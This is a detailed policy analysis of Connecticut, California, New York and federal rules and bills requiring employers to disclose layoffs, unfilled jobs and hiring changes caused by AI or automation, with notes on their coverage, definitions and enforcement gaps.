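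Federal law does not penalize an employer for leaving out the AI disclosure. Its fines and back pay are for failing to give the federal notice, which is complete without a line about AI. A worker might try to sue under the Connecticut act, which rules out private lawsuits in several other sections but does not mention them in this one. But the worker would have to show harm from the lack of an answer that the employer owed to the Labor Department, which seems nearly impossible.

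The department's Rapid Response Unit receives the notices and can still email an employer that forgot to answer the question, with almost no effort. Most large employers will probably answer once their lawyers tell them that a statute requires it. False answers are a harder problem, because the department would have to find out what happened to the work after the workers left, and the act gives it no new power to investigate.

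### The first two months

The Connecticut Department of Labor does not appear to have published a form for the answer or any guidance on it. In late November 2026, the department was still telling employers on its WARN page to send a signed letter giving the site's address, the dates, the number of workers and a contact. The page did not mention AI. The department had the same list on its website a year earlier, before legislators introduced the bill.

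Until the commissioner prescribes a form, the cautious course is for an employer to add a sentence with the disclosure to its letter. The employer could argue that it has no form to use, but that is a poor reason to say nothing, since the duty took effect on 1 October and the employer is writing to the department anyway.

Neither the department nor the press seems to have reported any employer's answer, though the public library of notices may contain some. It is still early, because employers only have to answer in notices served on or after 1 October. An employer that served notice that day and gave the full 60 days could not start its layoffs until 30 November.

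The University of Connecticut's Institute for Municipal and Regional Policy has until 1 January 2027 to report to legislators on ways to track AI-related layoffs, and will have at most three months of employers' answers to draw on. The act also calls for recommendations on what further data the Labor Department should collect, so the institute could propose adding details that employers can now leave out, such as the number of jobs affected and the technology involved.

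## What California's SB 951 requires

From 1 January 2027, SB 951 will require a California employer that makes a large layoff because AI or other automation is taking over the work to say so at the top of its layoff notice. The law requires much more detail than New York's form or Connecticut's statute, and employers must give that detail to workers as well as the state. But employers still decide for themselves whether automation was a large enough cause, and those that decide it wasn't can send an ordinary notice that doesn't mention it.

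The Assembly passed the bill 56 to 15 on 31 August 2026, and the Senate agreed to the final version 29 to 10 the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 30 September. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that Newsom signed several other union-backed AI bills that day, including limits on using AI to fire people.

### Which events need a notice

SB 951 requires Cal/WARN notices to include more information. It does not change Cal/WARN's thresholds, notice period or penalties, according to Littler's *California Amends its WARN Act (Again)* (2026).

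Cal/WARN covers any industrial or commercial site that has employed 75 or more people within the past 12 months, including part-timers. An employer must give 60 days' notice before any of these events at such a site:

- a mass layoff, meaning 50 or more workers within 30 days;
- a closure, which the law calls a "termination", meaning that operations stop or substantially stop;
- a relocation of all or substantially all operations to a place 100 or more miles away.

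An employer must give notice of a closure or relocation however few people lose their jobs. Suppose an insurer uses software to shrink a claims office from 90 people to 20 over ten months, letting a few go at a time, and then decides to close it. The insurer would have to give notice before the closure because the office had more than 75 people within the past year. The notice would cover only the last 20 workers, and the other 70 job losses would not appear in any notice.

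California's definition of a mass layoff also lacks the federal rule that adds up smaller rounds of cuts over 90 days. An employer that lays off 40 people in January and 40 more in March may owe a federal notice but has not made a mass layoff under Cal/WARN, so it does not have to give the AI details California requires.

Cal/WARN defines a layoff as a separation "for lack of funds or lack of work". A court would probably find that a clerk replaced by a machine meets this definition, even if the employer argued that there was no lack of work because the work still exists. SB 951 expressly addresses mass layoffs caused by AI, and that part of the law would cover almost nothing if such job losses didn't count as layoffs.

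The exceptions are narrower than the federal ones. Shouse Law, a firm that represents workers, notes that California has no exception for business circumstances an employer could not foresee. A company therefore couldn't shorten the notice because a new AI model unexpectedly proved able to do its staff's work. The law does make exceptions for disasters, war, seasonal jobs, and some project work in film, broadcasting, construction and related industries. A film studio that hires 60 animators for one production and lets them go at the end doesn't have to give notice, even if it plans to use AI for the next one.

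### What the employer has to disclose

If AI or other automation caused the event to the extent the law requires, the employer must add a heading and three pieces of information to its notice. Shouse Law gives the example of a Sacramento insurer that plans to replace 60 claims processors with an AI system. Its notice might read like this:

| What SB 951 requires | What the insurer could write |
|---|---|
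| A fixed heading | "This notice is for a technology displacement" |
| Number, occupation and work location of the layoffs substantially due to automation | 60 claims processors, Sacramento office |
| Job functions that the technology will automate | Reading claim forms, checking them against policies, approving routine payments |
| Specific category or type of technology | AI system that reads documents and recommends decisions |

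The job functions are probably the most useful item for workers. A claims processor who learns that the software will approve routine payments, but not handle disputed claims, has some idea which skills other insurers may still want. The law does not require employers to name the product or its maker. It also doesn't define how specific a "specific category" has to be, so some employers may just write "artificial intelligence".

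The notice goes to the affected workers, the state's Employment Development Department (EDD), the local workforce board, and the chief elected official of each city and county involved. SB 951 makes no exception for the workers' copies, so they should contain the same details as the EDD's. Connecticut employers have to give the answer only to the state's Labor Department.

The local board should also be able to use the details. Since January 2026, employers have had to state in the notice whether they will arrange help for workers through the board, through someone else, or not at all. Those that choose to arrange help have 30 days from the date of the notice to do so, according to EDD's *Amendments to the California Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act* (2026). A board that reads "approving routine payments" in a notice could plan its training sessions around that task.

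### What counts as AI or automation

The law defines AI as a machine-based or engineered system that "varies in its level of autonomy" and can "infer from the input it receives how to generate outputs". This definition, like Connecticut's similar one, covers chatbots and forecasting models but probably not programs that only follow fixed rules. It also covers a warehouse robot that uses a camera to work out how to grip a parcel. The system does not have to act alone, so software that drafts decisions for a manager to approve would count.

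An employer may have to disclose a system that isn't AI, because the duty also applies to "other automated technology", which the law does not define. That presumably includes self-checkout machines and conveyor belts that sort parcels, but not a better hand tool, which might still count as a "technological change" in Connecticut.

Whether a system is AI matters mainly when an employer describes the type of technology in the notice. Readers can use that description to distinguish chatbots from checkout machines.

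### When a layoff counts as due to technology

The law sets two conditions. The technology must be "replacing or automating employment positions", and it must have caused the layoff, closure or relocation "in whole or in substantial part".

The first condition excludes some layoffs that people commonly blame on AI. A company that cuts 500 jobs to pay for data centres is laying people off because of AI, but AI isn't doing their work. A tutoring company that loses its customers to chatbots is a harder case, because chatbots now do what its tutors did but the company hasn't automated any positions.

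Unlike Connecticut's question, the condition also isn't limited to the employer's own use of technology. A call-centre company that loses a contract to its client's chatbot might have to disclose this, even if it had never bought an AI system. It would then have to describe the type of system, which it might not know.

AI that helps people work faster causes a more common problem. Suppose 100 programmers with AI assistants can do the work of 150, and their employer lays off the other 50. The law should probably be read as counting those 50 as replaced by AI, because employers must state which "job functions" the technology will automate, and a function can be part of a job. But the wording is unclear enough that the employer could argue AI has replaced nobody, since the remaining programmers are doing the work. The same uncertainty could affect a great deal of office work.

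An employer can't avoid the duty by cutting staff before the software is running, because the notice must cover functions that "will be automated". This is clearer than New York's form, which by one account refers to technology the employer has "implemented". But a California employer must also specify the type of technology, which is hard to do without a particular system in mind. A company that cuts jobs in the general hope that AI will one day take them over probably falls outside the law.

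The second condition is how much of the event was due to technology, and the law sets no percentage. Suppose a bank lays off 80 people at one site, 40 loan clerks because software is taking over their work and 40 tellers because fewer customers are coming in. Half the layoff is surely a substantial part, so the bank would have to report the 40 clerks but could leave out the tellers. The state would therefore get a much better count than it would from New York's form.

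If only five of the 80 were clerks, the bank could argue that automation was not a substantial part of the layoff and disclose nothing. That reading fits the text better, though the clerks could reply that automation was the whole cause of their own layoffs. The condition applies to the mass layoff, and an employer counts individual jobs only after meeting it. EDD's totals will therefore tend to miss small groups of workers whose jobs an employer automates as part of a larger layoff.

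An employer adds nothing to its notice unless it meets both conditions. A notice with no addition is therefore as ambiguous as an unchecked box in New York. Requiring a "yes" or "no" answer, as Connecticut does, would have avoided this.

Employers also have more reason to avoid disclosure in California than in New York, because California's heading will be at the top of a letter to everyone losing a job, while New York's box is on a form for the state labor department. A company that dislikes the publicity will be tempted to decide that automation played an important but not a "substantial" part in its layoff.

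### What EDD has to publish

EDD must publish a summary of the technology displacement notices on its website as part of its regular WARN reporting. It must also post a statewide summary every quarter. The law doesn't set a deadline for either or specify what they must contain, so EDD could comply with a single total covering chatbots, robots and self-checkout machines. Separate figures for AI, broken down by occupation, would be far more useful, and employers will already have given EDD the information to produce them.

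The work may be slow because employers email their notices as Word or PDF documents, according to EDD's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN)*, so staff may have to read each one and copy out the numbers. The heading will make the right notices easy to find, though. EDD's instructions to employers do not yet cover the AI details, and may not until around the time the requirement takes effect. EDD issued its guidance on the previous change to the notice on 6 January 2026, five days after that change took effect.

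As enacted, SB 951 requires employers to disclose only layoffs, closures and relocations, although the California Assembly committee that analysed the bill was concerned that policymakers lacked reliable data on hiring freezes and disappearing occupations as well as layoffs. For hiring, the law requires EDD to report to the Legislature by 1 January 2028 on AI's effects on hiring practices, including its impact on industries and occupations in the state and its regions.

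The law lists four things the report could contain:

- recommendations on whether and how employers should give public notice when they stop hiring for a job because of AI;
- trends in hiring, by how exposed industries or occupations are to AI;
- how businesses use AI and how this affects their hiring;
- a summary of existing research.

EDD has to include only "one or more" of these, so a review of other people's studies might be enough. That would be a poor result for legislators who wanted new data. But the law gives EDD no new power to make employers answer questions about hiring, and EDD may have little besides those studies to use.

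For the report, the law defines a "technological cessation in hiring" as permanently ending hiring or contracting for an occupation or position because of the employer's use of AI or other automation. A newspaper that permanently stops hiring copy editors because software now checks its articles would meet the definition, even if it kept all its current editors. AI need only be the cause "in whole or in part", a looser test than the one for layoffs. The newspaper would not have to tell anyone it had stopped hiring, because the enacted law dropped the notice required by an earlier version of the bill and uses the term only to help define what EDD may study. The section on the report expires on 1 January 2029.

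### What happens if an employer leaves the details out

Workers who get late notice, or none, can already recover money under Cal/WARN. According to Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1402*, an employer owes them back pay and the value of their benefits, including medical bills that their health plan would have covered. The limit is 60 days or half the number of days they worked for the employer, whichever is shorter. The second limit seldom matters, because workers need about six months in the job to qualify for notice, and half of that is about 90 days. A worker who gets 25 days' notice could claim pay for the missing 35.

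An employer that fails to notify state and local officials can owe a civil penalty of up to $500 a day, or $30,000 over 60 days.

Neither remedy clearly applies to an employer that gives the full 60 days' notice but leaves out the AI details. Back pay is for failing to give notice "as required by paragraph (1) of subdivision (a)" of the notice section, which requires written notice to workers 60 days ahead, whereas the AI details are in subdivision (d). The daily penalty is similarly limited to the paragraph on notifying officials, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Labor Code*.

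A worker could argue that subdivision (d) determines what counts as a proper notice, so a letter without the AI details isn't one. This argument has some merit, because if the contents of a notice never mattered, an employer could also leave out the dates and job titles and owe nothing.

However, an earlier notice rule, for employers that move call centres abroad, expressly refers to the sections on back pay and the daily penalty, according to Counsel Stack's *California § 1410.5*. SB 951 contains no such reference. The comparison is imperfect, because the call-centre rule is in a separate article of the code and may have needed the reference more. Still, as in New York, a court would probably hesitate to award back pay to workers who had full warning.

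Even if the workers won, they might receive little. The law reduces back pay by any wages the employer paid them during the period of the violation. If a court decided that this period was the 60 days between the incomplete notice and the layoff, the workers' ordinary wages for those days would cancel out the back pay. The employer could also avoid the daily penalty, which doesn't apply if it pays workers whatever it owes them within three weeks of ordering the layoff. An employer that owes them nothing could argue that it has already met this condition.

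The state's Labor Commissioner is in a better position to act. The commissioner has had power to enforce Cal/WARN's notice rules since 2023, according to the law firm LCW. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1406* shows that this power covers all of "the notice requirements in Section 1401," where SB 951 put the AI details. The commissioner can examine an employer's books and records, order temporary relief during an investigation, and issue a citation.

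Those powers suit this problem fairly well. A software contract or a budget might show which jobs an employer meant to replace. The commissioner could perhaps order a corrected notice while the workers still had their jobs, which would help them more than a fine paid to the state. The size of any fine is uncertain, because SB 951 sets no amount for missing AI details and the existing fine of $500 a day is for failing to notify officials.

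Someone would first have to report the omission to the commissioner. EDD receives the notices, but it refers people who want to report a violation to the Department of Industrial Relations, which includes the commissioner's office. EDD has no reason to suspect an omission if the notice looks ordinary. Workers who helped train the software, or their union, are the most likely to complain.

### When the law takes effect

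SB 951 appears to take effect on 1 January 2027. California laws normally take effect on 1 January after the governor signs them, unless they declare themselves urgent or set a different date, and the final text of SB 951 does neither. Shouse Law also gives this date. Giella writes that the law will not take effect until July 2027, but this appears to be a mistake.

The July date probably comes from SB 947, which Newsom signed the same day. That law restricts how employers use automated decision systems, and it applies from 1 July 2027, according to GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

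SB 951 has no special rule for layoffs that happen after its start date but were announced before it. An employer that sends its notice in December 2026 can probably leave out the AI details even if the layoffs happen in February, because the law in force when it gave notice did not require them. An employer that gives the full 60 days' notice on 1 January 2027 can begin layoffs on 2 March at the earliest.

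## New York's bill for annual reports on AI and jobs

The AI Labor Information Act would require companies doing business in New York to tell the state every year how AI has affected their workforce, whether or not they have made a large layoff. The Legislature passed it in June 2026. Governor Hochul does not appear to have signed or vetoed it by early December, so it is probably still pending. If she signs it as written, the first reports will be due on 1 March 2027.

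### Where the bill stands

Senator Michelle Hinchey and Assembly Member Harry Bronson, both Democrats, sponsored the bill. Bloomberg Law's *New York Moves Toward Mandate on Disclosing AI Impact in Hiring* (2026) reports that the Assembly approved it first and the Senate followed on 4 June. The Senate vote was 38 to 22. Sources differ on the Assembly vote. Whittaker's *Legislature passes AI reporting requirement* gives it as 105 to 35, while O'Donnell Solutions' *2026 End-of-Session Legislative Summary* (2026) gives it as 102 to 38.

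New York's governor usually receives bills in batches, many of them near the end of the year. On 4 November, 388 of the 759 bills passed in 2026 still awaited Hochul's decision, according to *With Election in Rear View Mirror, Governor Hochul Must Decide the Fate* (2026), a statement from the public interest group NYPIRG. Clark's *Full list* (2026) reports that by 23 November she had signed 40 bills and vetoed 21 in one batch. Nobody seems to have reported a decision on the AI Labor Information Act. She has until the end of the year to decide, according to National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026).

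Hochul had taken no public position on the bill by late July, and her record on similar ones is mixed. She signed the RAISE Act, which regulates large AI developers, after negotiating softer terms, but vetoed a health privacy bill that she considered unworkable. In November she vetoed a bill that would have made AI systems warn users about inaccurate answers. She objected to its "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach" and thought it might violate free-speech protections, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026). The free-speech problem looks smaller for the jobs bill, which would have companies report facts about their own staff. But she could easily call it inflexible too, because a 51-person manufacturer would have to answer the same questions as Amazon. A veto is plausible, according to *New York Senate Passes Bill Mandating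 Annual AI Workforce Impact Report*, which the CHRO Association wrote for chief human resources officers.

Hochul could also sign the bill in exchange for changes that lawmakers would pass in 2027, known in Albany as a chapter amendment. Clark counted at least five such deals in the November batch. The law firm Thompson Coburn suggests in *New York Legislature Passes AI Workforce Impact Disclosure Bill* (2026) that a deal might postpone the first deadline. There is a good case for a delay, because if Hochul signs in late December, the Department of Labor will have about two months to write the forms, and companies will have to estimate AI's effects over a year in which many of them kept no records of those effects. She made a similar deal on a 2025 law against contracts that require workers to pay their employer if they leave early. According to Reed Smith's *What's new in New York employment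 law* (2026), she signed it that December, and amendments two months later narrowed it and delayed it by a year.

### Who would have to report

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the labor law* (2026) would require annual reports from any "business entity doing business in the state" that employs more than 50 people or is publicly traded. Those employees don't have to work in New York. A Texas software company with 60 employees, one of them a salesman in Buffalo, would seem to be covered, though it has far too few workers in New York to come under the state's WARN Act. A publicly traded company would have to report even if it had only five employees.

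The bill doesn't specify whether the Texas company should report on all 60 employees or only on the one in Buffalo. If companies chose differently, the totals would mix New York's job losses with those of other states. The bill also doesn't define "business entity". Montefiore, the Bronx hospital whose nurses' union says AI replaced 12 of its members, could argue that the bill doesn't apply to it because it is a non-profit.

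Legislators widened the bill as it moved through the Senate. The first version, in New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S8706B* (2026), covered only businesses "resident in the state" with more than 100 people, plus resident public companies. It also required them to report only layoffs due to "increased use" of AI. The final version changed this to "use", so a company could not omit a layoff because its use of AI had not increased since the year before.

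### What the report would contain

Each report would cover the previous calendar year and include at least three estimates:

- employees displaced, or whose hours fell, because of AI;
- employees hired, or whose hours rose, because of AI;
- positions "previously filled" that the business decided not to fill because of AI.

New York's bill requires AI to be the cause "in full or in part", which is a looser test than California's. The company in the earlier example that gave the work of 20 people to a chatbot would therefore have to report a figure of about 20.

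Companies would also have to report what they use AI for, how often and for how long they use it, what human oversight it has, and what they do to reduce risks. If they use it with sensitive personal data, they would have to explain how they store the data and control access to it. The state would learn something about data protection from these answers, but little about jobs unless companies chose to be specific about their aims.

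The bill defines only one term, "covered business." It doesn't define AI, although Connecticut and California both do. It also doesn't define "displaced," so a clerk moved from data entry to customer service at the same pay because of AI might or might not count. The bill is narrower than New York's layoff form in one respect, because it covers only AI and not other automation. A shop that replaced cashiers with ordinary self-checkout machines would not have to report those jobs.

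The bill does not require companies to report AI's effect on workplace tasks, although National Law Review writes that it does. A paralegal who used to draft contracts and now corrects AI drafts all day would not appear in any of the three estimates if her hours stayed the same. The department could ask about such changes, because the bill lets it add requirements about AI's effects on hiring and business. The bill also combines people who lost their jobs with people who lost hours, but the department could use its forms to count them separately.

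### What the state would publish

The department would have until 29 June, 120 days after the deadline, to send its own report to the governor and legislative leaders and post it on its website. The report would give combined figures for AI's effects on employment, broken down by industry, location and size of business.

The New York State AFL-CIO, the state's main union federation, told members in its *Legislative Alert* (2026) that companies' reports "would be publicly available". The bill only requires the department to publish its combined report. But it has no confidentiality clause, so a journalist could request a company's answers under the state's Freedom of Information Law. That law exempts trade secrets, and companies would surely invoke the exemption for descriptions of their AI systems. They would find it harder to argue that the number of people laid off was a trade secret.

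A company that fails to report could owe up to $500 a day, or $182,500 for a full year. Few would pay that much, because a company has 90 days to correct a violation after the state notifies it, and the labor commissioner must waive or reduce the penalty if she is satisfied with the correction. The bill doesn't mention false or careless estimates and adds no power to audit them.

### How a yearly report differs from a layoff notice

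Suppose an insurance broker with 200 full-time workers at one New York office starts using AI for its paperwork. During the year it lays off 20 clerks. Another 30 workers resign or retire, and it leaves their jobs vacant because the software does the work. The broker has lost a quarter of its staff, but it doesn't have to give a WARN notice under state or federal law, because 20 layoffs are too few and voluntary departures don't count.

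Under the AI Labor Information Act, the broker would have to report the 20 displaced clerks and the 30 unfilled positions. If it had hired two people to run the software, it would report them too. These reports would show AI's effects much better if office jobs disappear one or two at a time, as Molly Kinder of Hochul's FutureWorks Commission expects.

The vacancy question, however, covers only positions that someone has held before. If the broker had planned to hire ten more clerks for a new office but bought more software instead, it would not have to report those ten jobs. A growing company could therefore use AI to avoid a great deal of hiring without ever reporting an unfilled position. This may most affect young people looking for a first job.

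Some jobs could also be counted twice. The 20 clerks' jobs are "previously filled" positions that the broker has decided not to fill, so a manager who takes the wording literally might report 20 displaced workers and 50 unfilled positions. Adding the two figures would give 70 lost jobs instead of 50. The department could prevent this with one line of instructions on the form, but the bill doesn't require one.

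Yearly reports would come too late to warn anyone. If the broker laid off a clerk in January 2027, it would not have to report this until March 2028, and the state's figures could come out as late as the end of June 2028, about 17 months after she lost her job. She would receive nothing herself. The figures could still help the state decide which training courses to pay for, since that depends more on industry trends than on any one layoff.

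Companies might answer more candidly than they have on the state's layoff form, where no employer reported automation in the first year. They would have to answer the question, the state would not publish their individual answers, and they could report jobs AI had created as well as jobs it had eliminated. But a company could easily give an estimate of zero, which would be hard to disprove.

### The case for the bill

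Hinchey argues that the state can't prepare for job losses it has no way to measure. According to Whittaker, she said on the Senate floor that nobody knew how many jobs AI would eliminate or how much more New York would need from its unemployment system. In her written justification, she cited national data attributing almost 55,000 layoffs to AI in 2025, nearly 5% of the total. Giella reports that employers cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of all cuts. Those figures don't show how many of the jobs were in New York, and they leave out vacancies, which Hinchey also raised as a concern in her justification.

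Senator Michelle Hinchey has worked on the subject since at least May 2024, when she and Senator Kristen Gonzalez unveiled a bill described in her office's *Senators Hinchey, Gonzalez Introduce The Workforce Stabilization Act* (2024). The current bill is milder than one of her earlier proposals, which would have taxed companies that replaced workers with AI. Hinchey told National Law Review that people kept asking where the money would go, and "we didn't have a clean enough answer". Dropping the tax probably helped the bill gain support. Upstate United, a pro-business advocacy group, backs it, and the group's director called it thoughtful to collect information before writing broader regulations, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

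Unions see the bill as a supplement to the WARN Act. Mario Cilento, president of the New York State AFL-CIO, wrote that it would help policymakers decide "which areas should be regulated". Dan Maloney, who leads a federation of unions around Rochester, went further in the New York State Senate's August press release, calling the bill "a break wall against the AI tsunami", though it would not stop or delay any layoffs. Bronson said in the same release that the information would help the state create new routes into work and support innovation with safeguards, but he also spoke of "standing up to predatory corporate practices". That phrase will not reassure employers who suspect that the reports are a first step towards regulation.

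### Employers' objections

The Business Council of New York State, which has more than 3,200 members, opposes the bill mainly because it thinks companies can't separate AI's effects from those of the economy or an ordinary reorganisation. The council's *S8706-B (Hinchey)/A9581-B (Bronson)* calls this "statistically speculative and operationally impossible". That is too strong, because the bill asks for estimates and many cases are easy. The broker, for example, knows why it didn't replace its clerks. The council also says the state would punish companies for failing to report data that they can't isolate, but a company that sent in an honest rough estimate on time would face little risk of a penalty.

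The difficulty is more serious for the quality of the data. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, told National Law Review that most AI tools make workers more productive instead of replacing them, and that the bill doesn't distinguish between the two. Suppose two software companies each give their programmers AI assistants and later cut 50 programmers during a slump in sales. One company might report 50 people displaced "in part" by AI and the other none, and both could defend their answers. The state would add the two figures together and publish the total. Across thousands of companies, some of these differences would average out, but not if most companies tended to report the lower figure.

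Kevin Frazier, the legal scholar who supports asking about AI in layoff notices, is sceptical of the yearly reports. He warned that without a standard way of measuring AI's effects, the totals could lead lawmakers to "draw faulty conclusions", and that AI changes a lot within a reporting year. He would prefer the state to work with AI companies, which have more timely information about how people use their systems. However, a company that can see a customer using its AI to process claims usually can't see whether the customer has stopped hiring claims clerks.

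Senator George Borrello, a Republican, complained about the $500 fine and asked whether a business would have to report using ChatGPT to make an advertisement instead of hiring someone. The bill is fairly clear that the business would have no job loss to report if it had never employed anyone to do that work, but would have to count a marketing assistant it had let go.

Employers would bear some cost even when the answer was simple. The CHRO Association advises them to label layoffs, hiring freezes, merged roles and cuts in hours by their relationship to AI. This is sensible, since a manager can explain a vacancy much more easily when she decides not to fill it than the following February. The Business Council calls the burden severe but doesn't estimate it. Its objection that the department could keep adding questions is stronger, because companies can't budget for requirements the state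 hasn't written yet. The council also fears that the reports would expose trade secrets, and it expects federal law to override the bill soon.

The state could collect data in other ways. California has announced a public tracker that uses unemployment insurance claims, according to Workplace Privacy Report's *AI in the Empire State* (2026). The tracker requires no new reports from employers, but it would miss the broker's 30 vacancies because people claim benefits only after losing work. Borrello suggested that the Department of Labor survey employers instead. A well-designed survey of a few thousand companies, with follow-up interviews and a promise of confidentiality, might well produce better figures than brief reports from every company with more than 50 people. It would also cost employers less. But the department would have to persuade companies to take part, and those that had replaced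 the most workers might be the most likely to decline.

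## Bills in Congress and in other states

In Congress, one bill would require large companies to report AI's effects on their jobs to the Labor Department every quarter, and other proposals would add a statement about AI to federal WARN notices. None had become law by early December 2026. Several other states have considered disclosure bills, including some that would give displaced workers money or extra time in their jobs. A federal law could override state rules on AI, although the main 2026 proposal would not affect layoff notices.

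### The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2025) in the U.S. Senate on 5 November 2025. In June 2026, Representatives Steven Horsford and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and James Moylan, the Republican delegate from Guam, introduced the *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* (2026) in the House, with the same requirements as the Senate bill.

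The sponsors don't all describe the problem the same way. Hawley said AI was already replacing workers and that the public needed an accurate picture of it, according to a press release from the Office of Senator Warner (2025). Horsford complained that too many companies were using AI "as cover to push workers out", according to *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs* (Office of Congressman Steven Horsford, 2026). If he meant that companies blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, the bill would do little about it, because it relies on those companies' explanations.

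Publicly traded companies and federal agencies of any size would have to report. The Labor Department would have 180 days to write regulations specifying which private companies must also report, based on factors such as workforce and revenue. Until then, no private company would have to report, even one with 100,000 workers.

Companies would have 30 days after the end of each quarter to report four figures. Suppose a publicly traded bank starts using AI to process loans:

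| What the bill counts | What happens at the bank | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Layoffs | It lays off 40 loan clerks because of the software, and 40 tellers because fewer customers are coming in | 40 |
| Hires | It hires three engineers to run the software | 3 |
| Positions left unfilled | Ten clerks resign, and it doesn't replace them because of the software | 10 |
| Retraining | It trains 15 other clerks for new work because of the software | 15 |

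The bank would also have to report its industry code, and the department could ask for more information. The three state rules would not capture most of this information, since none of them covers hires, vacancies or retraining.

The federal bill would count a layoff as AI-related if it is "substantially due" to AI replacing or automating the functions of the people laid off. Employers would apply this test to each worker. If only five of the 80 people were loan clerks, the bank would report five, whereas in California it could argue that automation was not a substantial part of the layoff and disclose nothing. The federal bill covers only AI, so the bank would leave out jobs lost to ordinary cash machines. Like California's law, the bill doesn't make clear whether to count workers laid off because AI helps their colleagues work faster.

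The count of vacancies includes only positions that someone held "at any point during the prior quarter". If a clerk left in January and the bank waited until August to decide that it didn't need to replace her, it would not have to report the vacancy, because nobody held the job between April and June. It is normal for managers to wait and see how well the software works, so the count could leave out many jobs.

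The Bureau of Labor Statistics would publish a summary and the underlying data within 60 days of the end of each quarter, and would analyse the net effect on jobs every six months. Each summary would cover the disclosures companies submitted "during the quarter", but companies would usually submit their figures for January to March in April. Read literally, the bill would let the bureau wait until the end of August to publish figures on a January layoff, which is still much sooner than under New York's bill for annual reports.

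The bill requires confidentiality procedures only for private companies' data. The bureau might therefore publish figures for individual public companies. Those figures would interest reporters and investors, but publishing them would also give companies a reason to report zero.

Neither version of the bill penalises a company that ignores the duty or reports a false figure, while New York's bill for annual reports allows a fine of $500 a day. The department could make compliance easier by adding the questions to an existing federal survey, but that would not make the answers more accurate. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, a brief from an AI policy research organisation, reviews this bill and five others on AI and work, and asks whether anyone can reliably attribute layoffs to AI.

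The Senate bill has not advanced since its sponsors introduced it. PolicySoup's *AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act* lists the bill's last action as referral to the Committee on Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions. In December 2026, Giella still described both versions as bills in Congress. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, when all unpassed bills lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce them.

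### Naming AI in federal WARN notices

The *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate in December 2025, is mainly about improving forecasts and statistics. It would also amend the WARN Act to give workers basic information when AI is a "substantial factor" in a layoff, according to Senator Hickenlooper's office. Employers would have to describe the AI and how they use it, and estimate its share of the job losses, according to PolicyRisk's *AI Workforce PREPARE Act*. Ken Clark, who runs the Indianapolis workforce board, one of the local bodies that help laid-off workers, backed the bill before a Senate subcommittee in July 2026, in testimony titled *AI Is Not the Story We've Been Told*.

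A much larger proposal uses the same test. On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026). Much of the debate about it concerned its plan to override some state AI laws, but section 251 would amend the WARN Act. If AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff, the notice would have to state:

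- that it was;
- the type of AI and how the employer uses it;
- an estimate of the percentage of job losses attributable to it;
- what the employer did, if anything, to retrain workers before the layoff.

The company in the earlier example, which laid off 100 people and replaced 20 of them with a chatbot, would have to decide whether 20 replacements were enough to make AI a substantial factor in the layoff. If so, it would put AI's share at about 20%. The Labor Department would have to publish guidance on both questions within 300 days, and the duty would begin a year after the law passed. Employers would have about two months to read the guidance before then. New York has offered employers less guidance than this since it added its checkbox in March 2025.

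A good-faith statement would be enough. The law firm Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, writes in *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework* that this would protect employers from technical challenges to their percentages. That seems reasonable, since nobody can calculate them exactly, but it would also make a conveniently low estimate hard to challenge.

The draft has a larger gap, which may be accidental. It requires the statement only for a "mass layoff", which the WARN Act defines to exclude plant closings. An insurer that replaced its entire 60-person claims team with software would be closing a unit, which counts as a plant closing, so it might not have to mention AI. An employer that replaced only part of several large teams could have to disclose AI's role.

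Workers might find the draft federal rule easier to enforce than California's. The WARN Act allows back pay when an employer orders a layoff in violation of its section on notice, and the draft would add the AI statement requirement to that section. California's right to back pay refers only to the basic duty to give 60 days' notice.

The draft would also protect employees and contractors who report an "AI violation" to the government or a supervisor. An AI violation is any breach of federal law related to developing, deploying or operating AI, which could well include a WARN notice that concealed AI's role. An employer that punished a worker for reporting one could have to give the worker their job back and pay double back pay and damages. This protection would help because the people who trained the software or planned the cuts are the most likely to know that a notice is false. But the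 draft probably wouldn't protect someone who reported a false answer on New York's form, since that answer doesn't violate federal law.

Another section would require a study of a possible assistance programme for workers displaced by AI, drawing on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the programme for workers who lost jobs to foreign competition. The study would have to cover what evidence should show that AI displaced a worker. If Congress created such a programme, workers might use their employers' WARN notices as evidence, so the cause an employer gave for a layoff could affect whether they received benefits.

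Fisher Phillips reported that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, supported the draft early on, while labour advocates, civil society groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed it. The firm expected no progress before August and thought the draft might make headway in 2027. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that in July lawmakers introduced a separate bill, drawn from the draft, on audits and transparency reports for companies that develop the most advanced models. The layoff provision does not appear to have advanced with that bill.

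Another federal bill, the Fair Warning Act, would strengthen the WARN Act by lengthening notice to 90 days, covering employers with 50 or more workers, and adding 30 days' pay per worker to what employers owe for violations. Bloomberg Government's account of the bill does not mention any duty to disclose AI. But the bill would extend Connecticut's disclosure rule to more employers, because that rule applies to any employer that serves a federal notice. The bill had no Republican cosponsors in the House as of December 2025.

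### Bills in other states

At least seven states considered bills in 2026 that would make employers disclose job losses or hiring disruption due to AI or automation, according to LexisNexis. Only Connecticut and California appear to have enacted one. MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*, a survey from August, also lists proposals in New Jersey, Illinois, Minnesota and Pennsylvania. It found that most state legislation on AI and jobs calls for studying the problem before imposing duties on employers.

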